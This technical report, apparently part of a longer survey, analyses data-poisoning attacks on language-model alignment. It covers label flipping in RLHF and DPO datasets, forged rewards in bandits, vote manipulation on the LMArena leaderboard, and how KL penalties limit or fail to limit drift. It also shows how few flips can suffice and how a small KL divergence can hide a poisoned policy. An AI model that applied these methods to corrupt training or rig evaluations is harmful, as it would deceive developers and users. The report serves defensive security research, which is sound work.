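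The attacker's knowledge can matter as well. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a problem with n acceptable targets, only one of which has a positive gap. An attacker who knows the true averages can identify that target and attack with little manipulation. An attacker without this knowledge has to make CUCB try the candidates one after another, and the manipulation needed to find the right one grows exponentially with n. A random guess would be right with probability 1/n.

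These results don't apply directly to RLHF, because an annotator gives one label to a pair of complete responses, not an outcome for each part. They do show that the number of arms alone doesn't determine whether an attack costs too much. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with linear rewards. The attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the largest margin by which forged rewards can make the target policy look best. If that margin is positive, the attack needs only sublinear cost. Otherwise, the cost is linear. The test also applies to continuous spaces and to a set of acceptable target policies, if those policies all visit the same states.

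### Targets the model never produces

Having countless possible responses can still protect a language model in another way, because an attacker can't directly reward a response that the model never produces. When a model trains on its own responses, annotators compare only those responses, whereas a bandit learner can pull any arm, and UCB starts by trying each one. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) contrasts training on a model's own responses with supervised fine-tuning, which can train a model on text it would never have written.

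If a model produces a response from some class with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use this number to measure how well a model covers the best responses. The same arithmetic works for an attacker's target. This is what it gives for 100,000 comparisons, or 200,000 responses, if p stays fixed:

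| Probability of the target | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | Practically zero |

The last row is roughly the probability that a model produces one exact 100-token text if it gives each token a 50% chance. Having countless possible responses therefore protects well against an attacker who wants a particular text, but much less against one who would accept any text of a certain kind.

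Training in rounds doesn't necessarily help the learner find a rare target response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) consider online DPO with two possible responses and one comparison per round. They prove that for any β below about 0.087, some reference model gives the learner a fixed chance of staying well short of the best policy for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is only 6 rounds when β is 0.05, but about 134,000 when β is 0.01. The reference model gives the better response such a low probability that the learner may never sample it, and iterative DPO has the same weakness.

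The theorem assumes honest labels, but an attacker whose false labels consistently follow a forged reward would face the same obstacle. Xie and colleagues address it by giving the model a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. A developer who adds this bonus to find better answers may also make it easier for an attacker to reward rare responses.

Once the target appears often enough, the number of possible responses can quickly stop being an obstacle. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO on fresh batches of the model's own responses. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the model closer to the policy that the labels favour, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows as ln(1/ε), whereas training only on the initial model's responses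 takes on the order of 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000. If an attacker controlled enough labels to impose a consistent false preference, the same process would make the model produce the target more often.

A target can also become rarer during training. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO derives, then drives that response's probability close to zero even as the average reward rises, and takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent this. An attacker may therefore have to do more than give the target the highest reward. A short calculation shows that, in the same simplified setting without a KL penalty, forging a reward of one for the target class and zero for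 everything else would avoid the problem, because every step would raise the probability of the class.

### Attackers who supply the text

An attacker who can insert their own responses doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the target. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for training on a fixed dataset depends on how well the source of the responses covers the target, and here the attacker is that source. An attacker can also use a prompt to make the model likely to produce the target, as in *LLM Hypnosis*.

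Editing the model's own responses is an intermediate option. *MInTRL* (2026) uses such edits to help honest training on problems where the model rarely finds the right answer. N corrections can reach responses up to (1/ν)^N times less likely than those the model would normally produce, where ν limits how unlikely each correction may be. With ν = 0.01, three corrections can reach responses up to a million times less likely.

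The model may still fail to learn from text that is too different from anything it would write. Even when it learns to prefer the inserted responses, it may rarely produce anything like them, as Wu and colleagues found in their BenchDoor experiments.

### Leaderboards have few arms

Public leaderboards of language models, by contrast, have a short list of arms that people compare repeatedly. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public dataset from the leaderboard LMArena with 55 models and about 100,000 votes.

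| Attack | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cast each vote for whichever model helps the target most | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Vote for the target if it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Add comparisons in a language in which the target does well | 10,000 comparisons | 15 places |
| Enter copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Combine the last two | Both limits | 45 places |

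Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. The voting attacks require the attacker to recognise the anonymous models. In tests where a quarter of the answers came from the target model, Fleisig and colleagues' methods identified its answers with over 80% precision for most open-weight models and 40–50% for proprietary ones.

Despite the small number of arms, the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total, rather than sublinearly. Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter of its size to double, resampling old votes to enlarge it, and found that manipulating 10% of the votes produced about the same gain each time. A likely reason for this proportional growth is that leaderboards keep collecting honest votes on every model, whereas a no-regret learner stops comparing losing arms. On LMArena's main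 text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes, although nobody has tested the attacks at that scale.

Adding arms can even help the attacker. Adding ten copies of a model raises the target's relative score if the target beats that model more easily than its competitors do. This alone moved one model from 19th place to 4th.

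## Does a reward model that generalises help the attacker or the defender?

A reward model carries the lesson of one label over to other responses because it uses the same parameters to score them all. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers describing the response. If a false label records response a as the winner over response b, one training step changes the score of any other response z by

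η·(1 − P(a beats b))·φ(z)·(φ(a) − φ(b)),

where η is the learning rate and P is the model's prediction before the step. Suppose a and b differ only in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the response mentions a certain company. Then the score of every response with that mention rises by the same amount. If η is 0.1 and the model gave a 20% chance of winning, the rise is 0.08.

Because the reward model generalises, a false label affects the scores of responses far outside its own pair. But honest labels also affect other responses' scores, and the attacker may be unable to lower one score without raising another.

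### An arm that no cheap attack can promote

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study bandits in which arm i has a known feature vector x_i and an average reward of x_i·θ*. All the arms share the unknown parameter vector θ*. Their example has three arms and θ* = (1, 1), and the attacker wants the learner to prefer the first arm:

| Arm | Features | True reward | Reward if the learner believes θ = (α, 1) |
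|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + α |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − α |

A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, so continuing to alter the target's rewards would require too much total corruption. The target's unaltered rewards average 1, which fixes the second number in the learner's estimate of θ at 1. The attacker can still influence the first number, α. But the estimated rewards of the other two arms add up to 4 whatever α is, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1.

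Without the third arm, the attack is easy. The attacker can make the learner estimate θ as (−2, 1), which lowers the second arm's apparent reward from 3 to 0 and leaves the target's at 1. The attacker has to lower the reward by about 3 units each time the learner pulls the second arm, but a no-regret learner soon almost stops pulling it.

### The test for attackability

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test that works for any set of arms. The attacker looks for a forged parameter vector θ† that gives the target, x̃, the largest possible lead ε over every other arm:

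maximise ε, subject to

- x̃·θ† ≥ x_i·θ† + ε for every other arm i
- x̃·θ† = x̃·θ*
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ 1.

The second condition leaves the target's own reward unchanged, and the third keeps the forged rewards on the same scale as the real ones. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The problem is attackable if and only if the best ε is above zero. In the three-arm example, the target's lead is −1 − |α|, which is never better than −1. Without the third arm it is −1 − α, which is positive for any α below −1. (The third condition requires scaling the example's vectors down, but this doesn't change the verdict.)

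If ε is positive, the attacker feeds the learner rewards that fit θ† whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, and the oracle argument for ordinary bandits applies. If ε is zero or negative, Wang and colleagues prove that no attack can control LinUCB, a standard version of UCB for linear rewards, if the attack's total change to the rewards grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. LinUCB has no special defences, so the protection comes from the arrangement of the arms. The result doesn't guarantee that every other learner would resist.

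When each arm has a separate feature, the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards without changing the target arm's reward. Ordinary bandits are therefore attackable, as long as the limit on ‖θ†‖ allows large enough reductions.

Passing the test doesn't always mean that an attack needs little poisoning. Suppose the third arm has the features (−0.9, 0), a case adapted from the paper. The target then wins only if α lies between −1.11 and −1, and its lead, ε, can't exceed 0.053. The bound on how often LinUCB pulls the other arms grows with 1/ε, so even at the largest possible lead it is about 19 times as high as for a lead of 1.

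An attacker who doesn't know θ* also has to measure the target's true reward before choosing θ†. Wang and colleagues give an attack that does this and prove that the total corruption it needs grows roughly as T^(3/4) against LinUCB. The bound grows as T^(4/5) against Robust Phase Elimination, which is designed to tolerate corruption. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(4/5) about 63,000, while ln T is about 14. Both rates are sublinear, but much less favourable to the attacker than the logarithmic rate for separate arms.

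In simulations with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the attacks controlled both algorithms at sublinear cost. The researchers redrew each problem until it passed the test, so the results don't show how common attackable problems are. A short calculation, not from the paper, suggests they are common in this setup. All simulated arms had feature vectors of length one, so if the target's true reward c is positive, the attacker can choose θ† = c·x̃, which gives the target a reward of c and every other arm less. In the three-arm example, the target is protected partly because its feature vector is less than half as long as the others.

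### Comparisons remove some of the protection

The three-arm example depends on honest numerical rewards for the target. Preference labels don't provide these, and another calculation for this report suggests that their absence matters a great deal.

Suppose the learner has the same three arms and receives comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The attacker forges every comparison that involves a rival so that it fits θ† = (0, −1). The target's apparent reward is then −1 and each rival's is −2, so the target beats either rival 73% of the time. A no-regret learner ends up comparing the target with itself in almost every round. Those comparisons carry no information about θ, so they never contradict the forged ones. The attacker therefore alters only a sublinear number of results to promote an arm that no such attack could promote in the earlier example.

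When the feedback consists of comparisons, a linear reward model protects a target only if no θ† can make it the best arm. This happens when the target's features are a weighted average of its rivals' features. For example, a target at (0, 2), halfway between the two rivals, could never beat both.

The calculation assumes that the learner eventually stops comparing different responses, but a policy that keeps sampling varied responses would not stop. Developers could also restore the missing information by regularly comparing the model's current response with a fixed baseline. If the baseline had a reward of zero, the target would win 73% of honest comparisons. That would fix the target's reward at 1 and make the original example unattackable again.

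### The same test for sequences of actions

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes several actions in a row and both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in shared features. The forged rewards now have to satisfy

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

for every other action a in every state s that the target policy π† can reach. Q† is the total forged reward the agent can expect from an action and everything that follows it. As before, the forged rewards must equal the true ones wherever the agent follows the target policy, and their parameters must stay within a limit. The verdict again depends on whether the largest possible ε is positive. With only one step per episode, this reduces to the test for linear bandits.

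Real control problems are rarely linear, so the researchers first trained a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear, then applied the test to those features. For each of three simulated tasks, they collected 100 versions that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust, and ran the attack on each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Behaviour the attacker wants | Attack succeeded when the test predicted success | Attack failed when the test predicted failure |
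|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

These figures depend on whether the agent learned the attacker's policy. The attack cost gave similar results. It grew sublinearly in all the versions classified as attackable, and did not in 92% to 95% of the others.

Retraining the features on the same task could change the verdict, because training is partly random. Whether an attack needs little poisoning can therefore depend on which features a network happens to learn. The paper doesn't guarantee that a verdict about the learned features also holds for the original task.

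### Many sets of labels train the same reward model

Shared parameters can also reduce the number of labels the attacker has to flip. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, look for the fewest flips in a fixed dataset that would produce a given reward model. They start with a reward model that has n fixed features from a language model and in which only the weight on each feature is trained. The dataset has N pairs of responses.

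For each pair i, let d_i be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let p_i be the probability that the label favours the first. Training under Bradley-Terry settles on weights w for which

Σ d_i·p_i = Σ d_i·σ(w·d_i).

The labels appear only on the left, in a sum with one component per feature, so any two sets of labels with the same sum train the same reward model. If there are far more pairs than features, many sets of labels train the same model, and the attacker can choose the one that needs the fewest flips.

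To find it, write the honest probabilities as a vector p_O and those of an existing attack as p_A. Put the differences d_i side by side in a matrix Φ. The cheapest change ζ solves a convex program:

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(p_A − p_O) and 0 ≤ p_O + ζ ≤ 1.

An invented example with a single feature shows where the saving comes from. In four pairs, the winner under the honest labels exceeds the loser by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units of this feature. Flipping the first three labels reduces the sum of the winner-minus-loser differences from 6 to 0, which makes the reward model ignore the feature. Flipping only the fourth label also reduces the sum to 0 and gives exactly the same reward model, so the attacker needs one flip instead of three.

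The projection Φ†Φ, where Φ† is the pseudoinverse of Φ, removes the part of a planned change that Φ maps to zero. In the example, it turns the plan (−1, −1, −1, 0) into (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75). The attacker can make a fractional change by flipping only some of the labels for a pair that several people have judged.

Kusaka and colleagues use the projection to bound the minimum cost. Let Δ = p_A − p_O be the planned change and D = Φ†ΦΔ its projection. If the cost is the number of flips, then

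- the minimum is at least the sum of the squared entries of D divided by the largest absolute entry
- the minimum is at most ‖Δ‖, the cost of the original plan, or ‖(a·Δ + b·D)/(a + b)‖ if that is lower.

Here a measures how far the projected labels stray outside the range from 0 to 1, and b measures how much room the planned labels leave inside it. If a is zero and b is positive, the upper bound is the cost of D. If the plan sets any label to 0 or 1, b is zero and the formula does not guarantee a saving, although one may still exist. In the four-pair example, the lower bound is exactly 1 flip, which the attacker achieves. The projected change itself would take 1.5 flips.

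When the reward model's features are fixed, using a richer set never reduces the minimum number of flips needed to reach the same reward function, because each extra feature adds a condition that the flips have to satisfy. In synthetic tests, the attacker could save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

### How many flips this saves in practice

Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on an existing attack that makes a model's responses longer by flipping 5% of the labels. They calculated the savings as if the features were fixed, but then trained the whole language model with DPO. The table orders the results by the number of pairs per feature, which follows from the sizes they give:

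| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Fewer flips | Increase in response length, original attack | Increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
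| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with slightly fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce flips at all. The largest reduction, from about 8,040 flips to 5,600, also halved the effect on response length, so the attack with fewer flips did less damage. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are better evidence that fewer flips can do equal damage, because the effect there stayed about the same or grew.

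The attack still flips thousands of labels after these reductions. The reductions don't show that the required share of flips falls towards zero as a dataset grows.

### When flips add up and when they don't

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reaches a similar result for log-linear DPO, the simplified form with fixed features. In this form, flipping a pair's label shifts the training loss gradient by exactly β times the difference between the winner's and the loser's features.

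The shift is the same whatever the policy has already learned, because the pulls of the honest and false labels always add up to the same total (σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1). If the policy is confident in the honest label, that label pulls weakly and the false one strongly. If the policy is unsure, the two pulls are closer in strength.

The attacker therefore has a fixed collection of vectors, one per label, and needs a small subset whose sum cancels the clean gradient at the target policy. This is a sparse approximation problem. Finding the best subset is computationally hard in general, and there may be no suitable subset.

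The paper also proves when K flips can't be enough. Let G again be the length of the clean gradient at the target, B the largest shift from any one flip, and μ the largest absolute cosine between the shifts from two different flips. No choice of K flips can hold the model exactly at the target if

G² > B²·(K + μK(K − 1)).

Suppose G is 20 times B. If all the shifts are at right angles (μ = 0), the attacker needs at least 400 flips. This lower bound falls to 59 if μ is 0.1, and to 20 if some shifts point the same way (μ = 1). With separate arms, flips on unrelated pairs produce shifts at right angles, which combine poorly. Shared features can align the shifts, which helps the attacker if the common direction leads towards the target.

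The paper tests its algorithms on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with fixed features from the small language model DistilBERT. In the test with 50 comparisons, two algorithms recovered all seven of the researchers' flips. After retraining, the attacked policy was at a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the intended one.

In the test with 401 comparisons, the faster algorithm worked better on pairs whose shifts pointed in less similar directions. Similar shifts can reduce the number of flips needed, but they make it harder to identify a particular set of flips, which matters less to an attacker who would accept any set that works.

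When the features are trainable, as in a neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by an amount that changes with the parameters. Even a set of flips that exactly cancels the gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that training will end there.

### Promoting a single response

An attacker may care only about how one response ranks. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker targets the response that a clean reward model scores lowest and tries to make the poisoned model score it above the others. A simple version of the attack flips comparisons in which the losing response resembles the target.

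Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, with about 30,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave a success rate of 100% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They ran this experiment only once because of the compute it required.

They attribute much of the result to the many identical responses in the dataset, which makes it weaker evidence about generalisation. If the target appears in many pairs, an attacker can promote it by flipping the comparisons in those pairs, and this would also work against a learner that kept a separate score for each response.

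The attack also worked on language models trained on the poisoned rewards. Flipping 1% of the labels made the trained model choose a randomly selected target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Flipping 5% raised this to 99%. Promoting one response is a narrower goal than Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor, which may explain why 1% was enough.

Attacks on other kinds of data needed more poison. In a simulated hopping task, flipping 5% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of just over 60%, and flipping 10% gave about 90%. In two other simulated movement tasks, flipping 10% gave only slightly more than 50%.

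Wu and colleagues also compared two reward models, a neural network and a linear model, on Amazon product reviews, using the same text features as input. The attacker reached a 100% success rate by flipping 5% of the labels for the neural network and 10% for the linear model. The two models had almost the same accuracy on clean test data, at 92.3% and 91.5% respectively. The neural network fitted all of its clean training labels, while the linear model fitted 92.3%. The network's ability to fit individual labels may have made it easier to promote one bad response without disturbing the rest.

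### Do real reward models behave like separate arms?

A reward model with enough independent features to fit any set of scores would behave like a bandit with separate arms. Φ†Φ would not alter any planned change, so it would not reduce the number of flips the attacker needs. The arrangement of the arms would not protect the target either.

Real reward models are closer to this extreme within a single prompt than across a whole dataset. Thousands of features are enough to distinguish a few dozen responses to one prompt, so the target's features are unlikely to be an exact average of its rivals'. Across prompts, the same features have to fit far more comparisons. The Llama 2 models in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments have 4,096 or 5,120 features. With 5,120 features, the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta used for Llama 2 would be about 570 per feature, more than ten times the highest ratio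 in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments.

Training the features makes the protection less reliable. A linear model may be unable to represent the attacker's forged rewards, but a network can learn new features that separate the target from its rivals. Some protection may remain when the target policy covers many prompts, because it must satisfy many conditions at once. But the control experiments show that the verdict can change from one training run to the next. None of these papers applies the attackability test to a language model's reward features.

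The attacker may still need fewer flips when the reward model's features are trainable. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for the defender, the flips have to satisfy only one condition, as if the reward model had a single feature. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the network can learn such a feature. It also counts an attack as successful if the forged reward model is one of several that fit the labels equally well, though training might settle on another. Still, Kusaka and colleagues measured the reduction in flips on models with trainable features.

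Real reward models seem to help the attacker more than the defender. They are flexible enough to rank the attacker's preferred response above the alternatives, and they share enough parameters across responses that false labels on some responses also change the scores of similar ones. The attacker's advantage should be greatest when the target is broad and few honest labels cover it.

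## How far can poisoned labels move a model tied to a reference model?

A bandit learner can drop an arm completely, but a KL penalty stops a language model from dropping any response its reference model would produce. How much this limits an attacker depends on the penalty weight β, the range of the rewards, and whether the reference model stays fixed.

### The limit on drift

The best policy under the penalty is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Suppose the rewards for a prompt run from a to a + R. Then exp(r/β) lies between exp(a/β) and exp((a + R)/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

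exp(−R/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β).

Wu and colleagues prove this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. With R = 1, the largest possible factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Suppose the reference model gives the attacker's target a probability of 0.0001, and false labels make the target's reward higher than every other response's by a margin m. The penalised optimum multiplies the target's odds by exp(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 in 9,999 to 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 0.03%.

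| Target's probability in the reference model | After a margin of 1, β = 0.1 | After a margin of 1, β = 1 | Margin needed for 90%, β = 0.1 | Margin needed for 90%, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 0.01% | 69% | 0.03% | 1.14 | 11.4 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 0.0003% | 1.60 | 16.0 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | Practically zero | Practically zero | 7.1 | 71 |

Under Bradley-Terry, exp(m) is the ratio of the target's wins to its losses, so the target's odds at the penalised optimum are its reference odds times (wins/losses)^(1/β). With three forged wins for every loss, the odds increase by a factor of 3 at β = 1 and by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at β = 0.1.

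To raise the target's probability from 0.01% to 90%, the attacker therefore needs the target to win 76% of its comparisons when β is 0.1. When β is 1, the target can lose only about one in 90,000 comparisons, so a few honest labels would make the attack fail.

### Why an attack with sublinear cost should eventually fail

The bound also sets a minimum on how often the model produces each response, which changes how the attack cost grows. The following argument, which is not a published theorem, assumes that β and the reference model stay fixed, that the learner keeps its reward estimates within a range R, and that there are finitely many prompts and responses, each with its own score. It also assumes that people compare random pairs of the current model's responses and the learner pools all labels with equal weight.

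1. Whatever the labels, the policy gives each response a probability of at least π_ref(y|x)·exp(−R/β).
2. Any two responses to a prompt therefore meet in at least some fixed share c of all comparisons. After T comparisons, they have met at least c·T times on average.
3. If the attacker flips o(T) labels in total, the flipped share of those c·T comparisons goes to zero.
4. The observed win rates approach the honest ones, and so do the rewards and the policy.

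To keep the win rate of just one pair wrong by Δ, the attacker has to flip at least about Δ·c·T labels, a number that grows linearly with T.

Bandit attacks need little corruption because a learner with low regret stops pulling the other arms. Under a KL penalty, however, the best policy itself produces responses other than the one with the highest reward. These responses add no regret, so even a learner with very low regret keeps producing them.

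The case with β = 0.1 shows how many labels an attacker may have to flip. Suppose the target's true reward is 0 and every other response's is 1, and the attacker forges labels to reverse these rewards. The attack raises the target to 69% of the model's responses, but the other 31% stay off target for as long as training lasts. If annotators compare two random responses from the model, 43% of comparisons put the target against a rival. The target would win 27% of these with honest labels, and the attacker needs it to win 73%, so the attacker flips 46% of them. That is 20% of all comparisons, or about 198,000 in a million, compared with a bound of 127 for one rival in the dueling-bandit example.

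The attacker also has to keep forging labels to keep the target's probability high. Suppose the attacker stops, and honest comparisons between the target and its rivals then accumulate to 31% of the number of forged ones. The target's pooled win rate falls from 73% to 62%, and its probability under the model drops from 69% to 1.5%, because the exponent 1/β magnifies the effect of honest labels as much as that of forged ones.

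### When the minimum is too small to matter

The guaranteed rate of off-target responses can be extremely low. Suppose the reference model produces the target 1% of the time and the attacker forges a margin of 2, again with β = 0.1. At the optimum, only one response in 4.9 million is off target. A million further comparisons use two million responses, and on average only 0.4 of those would be off target, so the attacker has almost nothing left to flip. In theory, the number of labels the attacker must flip still grows linearly with the number of comparisons, but no real training run would last long enough for that growth to appear. In practice, such a model behaves like a bandit learner that has settled on the target.

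Shared parameters complicate the argument too. If the reward model is linear and can represent the true rewards, honest labels should still outweigh false ones, provided that the sampled pairs differ in every direction that matters. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, because false labels may change the scores of responses that nobody compares, and honest labels on other responses may not change them back.

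The argument also needs honest labels on the prompts the attacker cares about. Prompts with a backdoor trigger never get honest labels, however long training lasts. The tie to the reference model still limits how far the model can move on such prompts, but it doesn't force the attacker to keep poisoning labels.

### What theory says about learning with a penalty

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse in their paper on greedy sampling shows how much the choice of pairs matters. In each round, it takes one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It then refits its preference model to all the labels so far and moves to the best policy under that fit, with no bonus for exploration. The regret is at most a constant times

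exp(1/β)·d·log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate preference models, d measures how complex they are, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A loose anchor therefore weakens the guarantee for the honest learner as well.

Wu and colleagues assume honest labels, but their sampling rule would hinder an attacker. In the example above, 69% of comparisons would put the target against a rival, and the attacker would have to flip 32% of all labels. A more successful attack would require flipping an even larger share. If the current policy produced nothing but the target, almost every comparison would still include a rival from the reference model. The number of flipped labels would then grow steeply and linearly with the number of comparisons, even at values of β where the minimum sampling rate is negligible. The drawback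 of the rule is that half of the responses people label come from an outdated model.

Low regret alone does not imply this kind of persistence. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that regret can grow as slowly as (log T)² under any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, if the responses cover the feature space well enough. Some of these penalties let the policy drop a response completely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that under a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the policy can give zero probability to a response that the reference model produces. If the model supplies both responses in each pair, comparisons with that response stop, as they do in a bandit.

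These regret bounds assume that the learner's model can represent the truth. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They let every candidate reward function be wrong by up to ζ somewhere, and bound the regret by a constant times

(1/β)·[d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

The second term grows linearly with the number of rounds, so a permanent error can cause a loss in every round. That loss is quadratic in the error. At β = 0.1, the term allows a loss of 0.1 units per round for an error of 0.1, but only 0.001 for an error of 0.01. If an attacker's forged labels acted like such an error, small distortions would do very little damage by this measure.

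The comparison with an attack is only an analogy. Hong and colleagues study a learner whose model is too simple but whose feedback is uncorrupted apart from random noise. The feedback consists of numerical rewards, and they leave preferences to future work.

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) gives a regret bound under corrupted rewards, but for ordinary bandits. The bound is for a regularised version of EXP3, an algorithm that picks arms at random with weights that grow exponentially in their estimated rewards. The regularised algorithm still has near-optimal regret on clean data, so it must almost stop pulling arms that look bad. Ma and Zhou's result for no-regret learners therefore implies that an attacker who can alter any reward should still succeed with total corruption that grows sublinearly in the number of rounds. Such regularisation may increase the corruption needed,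 but does not make it linear.

### Unanimous labels remove the limit

The drift bound needs a limit on the rewards, and DPO doesn't have one. If one response beats another w times and loses l times, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when

β·log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β·log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] = log(w/l).

When the first response wins 99 of 100 comparisons and β = 0.1, its odds over the second rise by a factor of 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. If it wins every comparison, then for any positive β the right-hand side is infinite and the training loss keeps falling as the second response's probability approaches zero.

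According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and in effect ignores the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports their explanation that DPO removes the regularisation that a separate reward model provides.

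An attacker doesn't need to corrupt many labels to make a preference look unanimous. In a dataset with one label per pair, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, every preference already looks unanimous. Early stopping, the learning rate and the influence of other pairs on the same parameters are then the main limits on how far the model moves from the reference model.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rewards a response with its probability of winning instead of a Bradley-Terry score. In the notation used so far, the objective that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out for IPO is

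E[P(y beats y′)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed comparison policy. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the drift bound applies with R = 1.

The attacker gets only half of that range. Suppose false labels make the target beat every rival every time, while the rivals are evenly matched with one another. The target's average win rate is then exactly 0.5 higher than a rival's, whatever the comparison policy. At β = 0.1, the target's odds rise by a factor of at most e⁵, or 148, which would raise its probability from 0.01% to 1.5%. Under DPO, the same labels would put no limit on the increase. The values of β for IPO and DPO are not directly comparable, since a developer who uses IPO might choose a smaller one to let honest labels have enough effect.

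IPO can also fail to keep a model close to the reference model. Its loss on real data controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. *Preference as Reward* notes that many policies can satisfy all those ratios, and some of them are far from the reference model. The probabilities of responses that appear in no pair can therefore drift.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

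In RLHF with a separate reward model, the danger is a few responses with extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the learned reward into true usefulness and an error. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

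As an invented example, suppose the reference model's chance of producing a response with a reward above t is 1/t², so the reward exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 responses gains at least 10 units of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is only about 0.001 units. A developer monitoring the divergence would see almost no change.

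A small divergence therefore does not rule out a successful attack, because a policy can behave normally 99.9% of the time and produce the overrated response the other 0.1%. If the reward is heavy-tailed and unbounded, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because the average that defines Z is infinite.

With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence guarantees a small change in average reward. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

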